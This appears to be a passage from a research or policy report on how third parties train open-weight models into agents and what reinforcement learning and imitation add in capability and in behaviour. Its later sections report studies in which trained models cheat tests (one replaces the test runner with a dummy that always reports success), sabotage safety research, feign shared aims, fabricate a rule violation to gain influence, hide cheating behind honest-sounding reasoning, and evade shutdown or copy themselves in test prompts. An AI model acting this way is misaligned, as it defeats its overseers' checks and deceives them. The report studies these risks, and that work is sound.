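| AWS Bedrock | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B (open) | Responses to prompts | Scoring code only | Amazon | Not stated |
| Fireworks AI | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and others (open) | Many turns | Yes | Fireworks or the customer's cloud | Not stated |
| Downloaded weights | Any open model | Anything the trainer can score | Yes | Anywhere | None |

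### Free software for people who hold the weights

To do what these companies do for their customers, someone who downloads weights needs one program to run the model quickly enough to produce thousands of attempts, another to calculate the updates, and software to provide the simulated workplace. All of this is available free. vLLM is widely used to run models. TRL, the Hugging Face library with the short GRPO example, calculates updates, as do SkyRL from the University of California, Berkeley, and other open libraries such as verl, prime-rl and slime.

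Environments were harder to share, because an environment written for one training library often didn't work with another. Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face started OpenEnv to fix this. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* announced a public hub where developers could exchange environments for training and deployment. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* announced on June 8, 2026, that the project was passing to a committee that included Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Unsloth, Modal and Mercor. Microsoft later joined, according to Hugging Face's project documentation, *OpenEnv*.

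OpenEnv gives every environment the same three commands. `reset()` starts a fresh task, `step()` carries out one action and returns the result, and `state()` returns the task's current status. A training program that supports these commands can use any environment that follows the standard, whether it contains a terminal, a browser or a company's internal tools. The standard also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, so an agent can train with the same interface it will use once deployed.

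Leading laboratories train a model together with its harness, and Hugging Face thinks this partly explains why products such as Claude Code and Codex keep improving. Its project is meant to give open models the same advantage. The project is still young, and Hugging Face tells users to expect rough edges.

The committee has deliberately kept rewards out of the OpenEnv standard. Hugging Face calls OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and leaves scoring to the training libraries. The interface therefore has no point at which anyone could check what a model is being rewarded for or how long its tasks last.

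### One training step with many turns

Suppose a developer wants an open model to get better at fixing bugs. One training step might go as follows, with illustrative numbers.

1. The training program picks a bug and calls `reset()` on eight copies of the environment. Each copy starts an isolated container with the faulty code inside.
2. vLLM runs the current model on all eight. Each copy of the model reads the bug report and writes a first action, such as a command to search the code.
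3. The harness passes the action to `step()`. The container runs the command and returns the output, which the harness adds to the text that the model sees next.
4. The model writes another action, and the cycle repeats until the model declares that it has finished or reaches a cap of 200 actions. If it edits a file at action 12, the edit is still there at action 150.
5. A grader runs a set of tests that the model has never seen. Three attempts pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0.
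6. The training program calculates advantages as in the earlier example with four rollouts: +0.625 for each of the three successful attempts and −0.375 for each of the other five.
7. The program adjusts the weights, copies them to vLLM and picks the next bug.

The cloud company CoreWeave rents out containers for this purpose and describes the same cycle, with the reward based on the container's final state or the quality of the whole attempt. Isolation protects the developer as well as the experiment, because a model in training may run commands that delete files or access the network.

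In this set-up, a single setting controls the length of the task, and the reward is a short function. The developer can raise the cap from 200 actions to 2,000, or replace the tests with a measure of profit in a simulated business, without anyone's permission. The software doesn't supply the bugs, tests or computing power, and longer attempts need more of all three.

### Who can refuse a job

With a closed model, a company that holds the weights can reject a customer, a reward or a type of task, and it can withdraw the trained model afterwards. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service shows that a company can end both training and the use of models that customers have already trained. Each company with a copy of the weights has this control, so as long as Microsoft offers GPT-5 training, a customer refused by OpenAI may still be able to train the model through Microsoft.

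A company that trains open models for its customers can also refuse a job. Fireworks runs the training loop and records every tool call an agent makes, so it could enforce a cap on the number of steps. It would have more trouble enforcing a rule about what the reward measures, because it lets some customers keep their reward functions private. A customer turned away under either rule could take the same model to a competitor or download it. Moving can be easy, since Amazon built its service to accept code written for OpenAI's, and a former OpenAI customer with prompts and a grader can start again there on gpt-oss or Qwen.

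Nobody has that power over a developer who trains downloaded weights on its own machines. If the developer rents the machines, their owner could refuse its business, but the owner doesn't run the training and may not know what the chips are computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that no one, including the original developer, can recall weights after their release. By June 2026, the weights of the strongest models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral were available to download, as were those of older or smaller models from five of the other six developers in the Institute's survey.

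## Controlled experiments on how much long-task ability reinforcement learning adds

Several research teams have run agent training on downloaded weights. In the most useful studies, the team tests a fixed starting checkpoint, trains it by reinforcement learning, and tests it again with the same harness. To learn about a model whose developer held back on agent training, a team would ideally start from a checkpoint with none, but most start from something stronger. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, for coding work, reinforcement learning applied directly to a raw base model tends to be unstable and not very effective, so open projects usually begin with an instruction-tuned model.

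Most of the scores below come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks in areas such as security, biology and system administration.

### A large model that could barely use its tools

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), most of them at the cloud company Nebius, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. That model fixed 11.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was writing badly formatted commands. Although it had already been instruction-tuned, it is a reasonable stand-in for a model whose developer left out agent training.

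The model first attempted 7,249 bug-fixing tasks ten times each. The team kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests and fine-tuned the model to imitate them, which raised its score to 20.5%. More than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. Each attempt earned 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they didn't, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. No stronger model supplied examples. The final score was about level with the 39.6% that DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger open model, scored in the same harness.

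The gain also held on newer bug reports that the team had kept out of training. The score rose from 14.5% to 35.0% on reports from May 2025, and from 14.6% to 31.7% on reports from June. But some of this improvement comes from learning to use the tools at all, rather than learning to work for longer. In the last stage of training, the team doubled the number of turns the agent could take. That added three points on SWE-bench Verified and made no clear difference on the newer reports.

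### Smaller models with a better start

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project with the Agentica team, started from Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length and fixed 23% of the bugs before training. The team trained it on 4,500 tasks for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 100,000 attempts in all. The reward was 1 if the new code passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Afterward, the model fixed 42.2% of the bugs.

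Together AI also lists what didn't work. After the team trained the model to imitate runs by Claude, 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. Two other collections of practice tasks helped little, often because the model failed every attempt at a task. Reinforcement learning with the model's written reasoning switched off also helped little. A third party that copies the published recipe can avoid these failures, but it may run into new ones if it moves to a new kind of task.

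*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, reports the broadest set of comparisons. The team had Gemini 3 Pro write 14,601 terminal tasks, each with a container, instructions and a program to check the result. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 76% of the checking programs were too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 11% of the tasks gave the answer away. After repairs, the team kept 13,565 tasks. Training ran for 500 steps, each using eight tasks with 32 attempts per task and up to 64 tool calls per attempt. The reward depended only on the outcome.

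| Study | Starting model | Practice tasks | Training steps | Reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7,249 | Over 100 rounds, after imitation | Tests pass, minus a length penalty | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 | 200 | Tests pass | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 2B | 13,565 | 500 | Final result passes checks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.9% | 5.3% |
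| Same | Qwen 3.5 4B | 13,565 | 500 | Same | Same | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Same | Qwen 3.5 9B | 13,565 | 500 | Same | Same | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Same | Qwen 3.6 27B | 13,565 | 500 | Same | Same | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| Same | Qwen 3 8B, after imitation | 13,565 | 500 | Same | Same | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The 4B and 9B models gained about nine points each, while the gain for the 27B model, the strongest of the four, was well within the noise. Ivison and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen 3.6 being much stronger than the 3.5 series to begin with. Alibaba presented Qwen 3.5 as a step "towards native multimodal agents", so these checkpoints probably already had agent training, and the experiment mostly measures what a third party can add to the developer's own training. A checkpoint without agent training would leave more room for improvement.

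The third party doesn't need a stronger model to write the practice tasks. When Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 3,100 tasks for itself, with the same checking and repair, training on them raised its score from 20.5% to 27.3%.

### Models too weak to learn from reward alone

A model with more room to improve gains nothing from reinforcement learning if it never succeeds. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, which does badly in the paper's harness. The model's score fell from 5.3% to 1.0% on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, rose from 1.3% to 7.8% on an easier terminal test, and barely changed on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

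They then trained the same model to imitate 10,000 recorded agent runs before reinforcement learning. Imitation brought it to 23.7% on the bug-fixing problems, and reinforcement learning raised that to 35.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, reinforcement learning doubled the score from 6.7% to 13.5%. Qu's finding on toy tasks, that demonstrations can make reinforcement learning work for a model that reward alone can't train, therefore also holds for at least one small agent.

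The practice tasks in that run were surprisingly short. Raoof and colleagues compared eight collections of tasks, and the best contained programming-contest problems rewritten as single Python functions, with solutions of about 20 lines. The agent never had to navigate a large project during this practice, yet it got better at fixing bugs in large projects. The team chose this collection using the same tests on which it reports the gain, so the reported gain is probably too large. Even so, the result weakens the case for a limit that restricts only the length of training tasks, because practice on short tasks can improve performance on longer ones.

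### Reliability and range

The scores so far are pass@1 averaged over many tasks. As with the single task discussed earlier, pass@k at larger k helps to show whether training added reliability or range. Consider ten tasks and three imaginary models:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: succeeds 10% of the time on eight tasks, never on two | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Sharpened: succeeds 90% of the time on five tasks, never on five | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
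| Expanded: succeeds 60% of the time on nine tasks, never on one | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The sharpened model does far better than the original with one attempt per task but far worse with 64, because training left it unable to solve three tasks that the original solves occasionally. The expanded model does better than the original at any number of attempts.

Researchers estimate pass@k from a fixed number of runs. If c of n runs at a task succeed, then

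pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53.

Models with the same pass@10 can differ widely in pass@1. In Golubev and colleagues' harness, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and their own trained model both had a pass@10 of 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but gpt-oss-120b had a pass@1 of only 22.8%, against 39.0% for the trained model. Training raised their model's pass@10 from 31.0% to 58.4%, and the trained model did better on one attempt (39.0%) than the original did on ten (31.0%). Ten attempts are too few to show that the original could never have solved the extra problems.

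### The dispute over new ability

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. They compared trained models with their starting checkpoints on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting checkpoints overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

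To check whether the base models were just guessing right, the team read the written reasoning on some of the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics test. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly at least once, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid argument. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' answers, which suggests that training had selected from existing lines of reasoning.

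The experiments did not settle whether much longer training would change the result. The best-known reply is *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as finding that prolonged reinforcement learning does widen the set of problems a model can solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* traced the disagreement to how thoroughly earlier training had covered a task, which suggests that the two findings may apply to different kinds of problems and so may not conflict.

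In the same paper, models of only 100 million parameters learned arithmetic problems set in one kind of story and saw few or none set in another. Reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to the second setting, even on the hardest problems, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. The threshold could be quite different in a real model. But if something similar holds for agents, a developer who wants to keep others from adding agent skills to a released model would have to leave out the reinforcement stage and also keep nearly all examples of agent work out of the earlier data.

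Reinforcement learning may be more likely to add new ability on agent tasks than in mathematics. Yue and colleagues studied single answers and named multi-turn interaction with an environment as one way past the limit they had found. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* still describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached", but the newer experiments suggest that training can exceed them.

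Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multi-turn programming, tool use, database queries and a grid puzzle. The trained models stayed ahead of their starting checkpoints as the number of attempts grew, but the lead depended on how many turns each attempt could take. On the programming tasks, training raised the 8B model's pass@8 from 56.8% to 66.5% with the full ten turns, but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of them.

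To find out why, the researchers put the 4B model, before and after training, into identical situations and scored its next action. The trained version chose better in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of puzzle situations, so its individual decisions had not improved. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes and keep going. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the trained version chose better about two times in three. It also completed 38.5% of the programming tasks after a mistake, compared with 22.9% for the original.

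The distinction between "sharpening" existing abilities and "creating" new ones matters less for long tasks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of making an acceptable move at each step, and one bad move ruins the attempt. It will complete a 30-step task about once in 800 attempts and a 60-step task about once in 650,000. The model can make every move the 60-step task requires, but a practical number of samples is very unlikely to include a success. Training it to recover from bad moves, so that one no longer ruins the attempt, can make the task achievable without teaching it any new moves. Zhu and colleagues found something similar on Terminal-Bench, where the trained model's individual actions were fairly ordinary for the starting checkpoint, but its complete runs were very unlikely to come from that checkpoint.

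A developer that samples its model before release could therefore underestimate what a third party will get it to do, and the gap would grow with the length of the task. The model's success on short tasks, or on the separate steps of a long task, would be a better guide than its success on the entire long task.

### Agents made by imitation

Supervised training, like reinforcement learning, can turn a model into an agent. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate 100,000 recorded runs of Z.ai's open model GLM-4.7, mostly on software repairs and computer-support questions. After this training, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

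DeepSWE started from the same model and reached 42.2% and 4.9% on those two tests. Across seven agent tests, the imitation-trained model averaged 44.8%, DeepSWE 26.7%, and the untrained model 22.8%. The comparison shows that imitation alone can produce a capable agent, but not that it is the better method, since DeepSWE was trained only on bug fixing, with 4,500 tasks.

The team ran more than 100 smaller experiments to choose its data. The strongest of five candidate teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, was the worst to imitate. Keeping only runs of at least five turns worked better than the other two filters the team reports. None of the three filters checked whether a run had succeeded. Recording more runs of the same tasks stopped helping somewhere above 30,000 runs, but rewording the tasks to add variety kept raising scores.

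*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a research agent that also learned its basic agent skills by imitating expert runs, from which its developers had removed repetition and broken tool calls.

Training by imitation can also reduce a model's ability. Zhai and colleagues trained a search agent with reinforcement learning on 200 practice problems, after which it solved 81 of 100 two-step questions. They also trained a copy of the original model by imitation on the same problems. The copy solved 73 questions, four fewer than the original model. Only the reinforcement-trained agent could solve nine of the questions, and only the imitator could solve one. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 50. The demonstrations were few and assembled from annotations, which may explain why the result differs from that of OpenThoughts-Agent. Yue and colleagues found that a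 smaller model could solve a wider range of mathematics problems after imitating a strong reasoning model.

The effect of imitation also depends on the starting model. Ivison and colleagues found that training models to imitate existing collections of agent runs lowered Qwen 3.5's scores by as much as ten points but raised those of the weaker Qwen 3 8B by as much as nine. If that pattern is general, imitation works best on models that lack agent skills, and a developer that held back on training those skills would release such a model.

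### Why a rule about rewards would miss imitation

A ban on outcome reward for long tasks would not cover the OpenThoughts-Agent model, because its training used no reward, only prediction of recorded text. Proponents of a limit regard that objective as comparatively safe, and Google and Anthropic sold this kind of training on some of their closed models. Any influence from outcome reward came earlier, when Z.ai trained the model that supplied the runs.

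Imitating a model's own successes is harder still to classify. In the first phase of the Nebius experiment, the model imitated only those of its attempts that passed the tests, so the outcome determined what it learned even though the training software never handled a score. The formula given earlier for a GRPO update subtracts the average gradient of the failures from that of the successes. Imitating only the successes amounts to leaving out the subtraction. A developer could repeatedly generate attempts, select the successes and train on them, and get much of the effect of outcome reward while describing every round as supervised training.

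A broader rule could also cover training on records of agents' runs, or at least on records selected by outcome. The rule would have to specify how to treat such records when they turn up in ordinary pretraining data, and what to do about large collections that are already public, including the one behind OpenThoughts-Agent.

One argument for the narrower rule is that imitation requires a teacher. If every developer stopped using outcome reward on long tasks, no new and stronger teachers would appear, which would slow progress at the frontier. But this would do less to stop a third party from bringing a held-back model up to the level of agents whose runs are already available.

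### Other work, longer tasks and larger models

These experiments measure ability, not refusals or honesty, mostly on tasks that a program can check. Transfer between such tasks is uneven. Ivison and colleagues' 9B model, trained only on terminal tasks, improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics, partly because it learned to use the terminal for geometry. DeepSWE improved at bug fixing and calling tools but got slightly worse on Terminal-Bench. The OpenThoughts-Agent model, trained on more varied data, improved from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical-records test and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a financial analysis test. The results give little evidence about work such as running a project or negotiating a contract, where success is hard to score and other people are involved.

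The tasks are also short compared with those at issue in the debate. Ivison and colleagues stopped training attempts at 64 tool calls, Together AI tested its agent with a limit of 100 steps, and the longest puzzle in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison allowed 70 moves. An agent that works for days has to keep track of its goals after it can no longer access the early part of the job, and it gets far fewer chances to practise. The studies report success rates on fixed sets of tasks, not the length of task an agent can complete, so one can't use them to calculate how much of the effect of a developer's restraint remains after fine-tuning.

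The evidence is thinner for very large models. The largest model with before-and-after scores here has 72 billion parameters, and Raoof and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only at 8 billion. *SETA* (2026) also applied it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger open model, using 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, looked at repeated sampling when it trained its Composer 2 model. Finding suitable practice tasks may be as much of an obstacle as getting enough computing power. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that the freely available environments often score attempts wrongly and are too easy to teach a frontier model much. A third party with a frontier model's weights might have to build harder environments before reinforcement learning added anything.

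## Controlled experiments on changes in behaviour and goals

Training a model to finish more tasks may also cause unintended changes in its behaviour. Discussions of fine-tuning often treat three such changes as one. A model may carry out harmful requests that it used to refuse. It may become broadly misaligned, deceiving people or giving malicious advice on matters unrelated to its training, without anyone asking it to. Or it may pursue goals more strongly, for example by gathering resources, resisting shutdown, or putting a high score ahead of its developer's wishes.

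A model can change in one of these ways without changing in the others. For example, a model that helps a fraudster on request has stopped refusing a harmful request, but it hasn't necessarily acquired a goal of its own. Proponents of a limit on training objectives worry mainly about goal pursuit, the change researchers have tested least.

### Refusals after training on demonstrations

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, used supervised training on harmless data. They trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to imitate agents doing ordinary web and coding tasks, and then gave the models harmful tasks as well as legitimate ones. All three got better at legitimate web tasks. They also completed many more of the harmful ones:

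| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 44.4% → 30.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 82.5% → 30.2% |

The last column covers the remaining tasks, which the model neither refused nor completed. Lost refusals account for 24 of the 38 points by which Llama's harmful completions rose, but for none of Qwen's rise. Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks, probably because it had learned to operate a browser. Before training, it completed only 3% of the legitimate web tasks. A developer that withholds agent training is partly relying on this kind of incompetence for safety, and a third party removes that protection simply by making the model useful.

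Refusals of harmful coding tasks fell in all three models, and also in two closed models that the team fine-tuned. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 40% to 37%. A customer's harmless training data can therefore reduce refusals even when the model's weights are private.

Hahm and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to add a short, automatically chosen phrase to the start of the agent's responses. This raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68% and reduced performance by less than 2%, but whoever runs the agent has to choose to use it.

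### Why Plaut found that safety persisted

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that most of the models' safety survived training for helpfulness, although Plaut had expected it to collapse. The experiments used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, half for training and half for testing. Each configuration took about 20 GPU-hours. Plaut used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two recorded attempts. This differs from both imitating a single demonstration and reinforcement learning on fresh attempts.

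Plaut trained each model for safety and then for helpfulness, and calculated

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

If a model scored 2.5 for safety after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 0.84. Plaut also found an average of 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

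Safety means different things in the two studies. Hahm and colleagues tested whether an agent would carry out a harmful request. Most of Plaut's tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could handle recklessly. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much. The original Qwen model guessed a figure and entered it in the records, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

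The two studies also differed in where the safety training came from. Hahm and colleagues measured the loss of refusals that the models' developers had trained. Plaut's models were careless to begin with, so Plaut had to add the safety training, using the same kind of tasks as the later helpfulness training. The safety training that persisted was therefore recent and closely matched to the test. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that it persisted because the helpfulness training was weak. The result gives developers some reason to include safety training on agent tasks before release, but little evidence about whether refusals learned in conversation will survive agent training by somebody else.

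### Refusals after reinforcement learning

Unlike the previous two studies, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) used outcome reward. It used about 1,400 harmful prompts from five collections to test Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Overall, safety stayed the same or improved.

Their explanation concerns the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Such training multiplies the probability of each course of action by w = e^(g/β), where g is its chance of success and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If s is the chance that a course of action is safe, then

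change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w.

Suppose a model responds safely to a request half the time. If safe and unsafe responses are rewarded equally often, the covariance is zero and training leaves the safe share at 50%. If unsafe responses are rewarded 90% of the time and safe ones 30%, the safe share falls to about 35% when β is 1, and to 0.2% when β is 0.1. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether unsafe responses are rewarded more often than safe ones, and on how far the trainer lets the model drift.

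This may also help explain Plaut's result. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in the attempts Plaut used for training, so favouring helpful attempts did little to favour less safe ones. Across all the trained models, though, gains in helpfulness tended to come with losses in safety.

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit that training rewards on harmless questions can spread to harmful ones, even though the formula treats each prompt separately and a mathematics grader gives no reward for answering a harmful prompt. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. When asked directly for something harmful, the trained models refused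 about as often as before (92.5% against 91.8% for Qwen). But when a simple stress test made them start searching early, the safety of their search queries was up to 69% lower than the original models'.

The original models tended to turn a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. Rewarding accurate answers favours queries that follow the request closely, and the trained models also wrote such queries for harmful requests. Over 200 training steps, accuracy rose as search safety fell. GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because GRPO assigns credit uniformly, which strongly reinforces whole attempts that mirror the request.

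A standard refusal test would have missed this loss. The team restored search safety to its original level by penalising queries that moved the model's internal state in a harmful direction, which took 0.3% more computing and did not reduce accuracy. *SafeSearch* (2025) similarly rewards a search agent for safety and usefulness together. A fine-tuning service could require customers to use such a reward, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can only recommend one.

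### From bad training data to broad misalignment

Researchers first noticed broad misalignment after supervised training. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then expressed hostility to humans when asked unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 examples and 43 training steps. To separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code.

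GPT-4o again became misaligned, but of the open models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in both runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task, so stopping training early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what they had learned. The large models that a third party would most like to retrain may therefore be the most susceptible, although a trainer who checks for the problem can often avoid it.

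Few third parties will deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many could accidentally reward cheating by using scoring programs as weak as the ones the Tmax team had to repair. Several studies have examined whether this kind of reward hacking spreads to other behaviour.

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, used supervised training on conversations in which an assistant cheats at low-stakes tasks. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then cheated at new and more realistic tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a narrow trick becoming a general habit of optimising whatever proxy is used for success.

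MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then found the effect in reinforcement learning (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training and told the model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its earlier training data. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developer's aims.

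Three teams have since tried similar experiments on open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempted replication at the UK AI Security Institute. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a smaller version built at Redwood Research. Yudelson and Ivanov let models discover the cheats for themselves.

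| Study | Training | Models | How the model learned of the cheats | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Supervised | Several | Demonstrations | In some models |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Anthropic's own | Prompt or invented documents | On all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Prompt, invented documents, or both | On some tests, in some runs |
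| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Reinforcement learning | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Trial and error | Almost none |

Jose and Stastny's training run used only 103 coding problems and 24 steps. They altered the tests to be wrong, so a program could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. A third party could afford to repeat a run of this size many times. But the setup is an extreme case because every honest attempt fails, whereas a real environment with weak tests would also reward honest work.

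Golechha and colleagues' results varied much more. Their models learned to cheat in most settings, but on two sets of general questions, the runs they list gave misaligned answers at most 12% of the time. Most of the increase in misalignment came from a scenario in which an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can fabricate a violation, and one version of Olmo 7B did so in 65% of trials. GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned than its starting point in the setting that combined documents with prompts.

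Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range of coding environments, and their models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, found many ways to cheat. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments. But their scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

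The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov gave them supervised training on bad data. The knowledge that the other teams supplied is a more likely explanation. Documents about cheating may teach a model to see "reward hacker" as a type of character, and in Golechha and colleagues' experiment the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov also suggest that a model that learns many different tricks acquires a set of techniques rather than an identity as a cheater. They can't exclude the possibility that their training was too short or poorly tuned.

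Third parties face less risk of misalignment when they train on honest tasks with a sound grader. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used an internal version of the company's commercial fine-tuning service to run reinforcement learning on 6,000 prompts. Some graders rewarded vulnerable code or inaccurate advice. Others rewarded secure code or accurate advice, and the models trained with those graders never showed misalignment.

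### Protecting a model before release

A developer might hope to prepare its model for bad training by others. Trainers can already use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't learn to associate cheating with having a bad character. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

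But the third party controls the prompts, so Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could train the same idea into the model beforehand. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to agree with this view, even under hostile questioning. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A larger or better-designed set of documents might work, but the experiment shows that a developer can't judge such protection by asking the model what it believes.

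Bad training can also make misalignment harder to detect. Golechha and colleagues found that when they penalised drift from the starting model, Olmo 32B learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. In Cho and colleagues' theory, the same penalty protects safety, but it can also keep a model's words close to the original while its actions change.

### Direct tests of goal pursuit

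None of this establishes that outcome reward gives models goals. The trading scenario offers the AI more influence, for example, but a model might frame a colleague because it is imitating a villain, not because it is seeking influence. A more direct test is to compare checkpoints from the same training run on resource-seeking, resistance to shutdown, and similar behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran such a test on Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Each of 16 checkpoints answered the same 76 prompts, which gave the model a chance to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a system, deceive someone, hide unwanted behaviour, or feign agreement. In one prompt, the model had to report on a delayed project to a boss who might replace it.

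After supervised training, 25.0% of the responses showed this kind of behaviour. Preference training raised the share to 38.2%. During reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it rose to 46.1% at step 200, an increase small enough to be noise, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the supervised checkpoint and the end of training, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour and three started to, a split that would arise by chance about one time in 50. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the share also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

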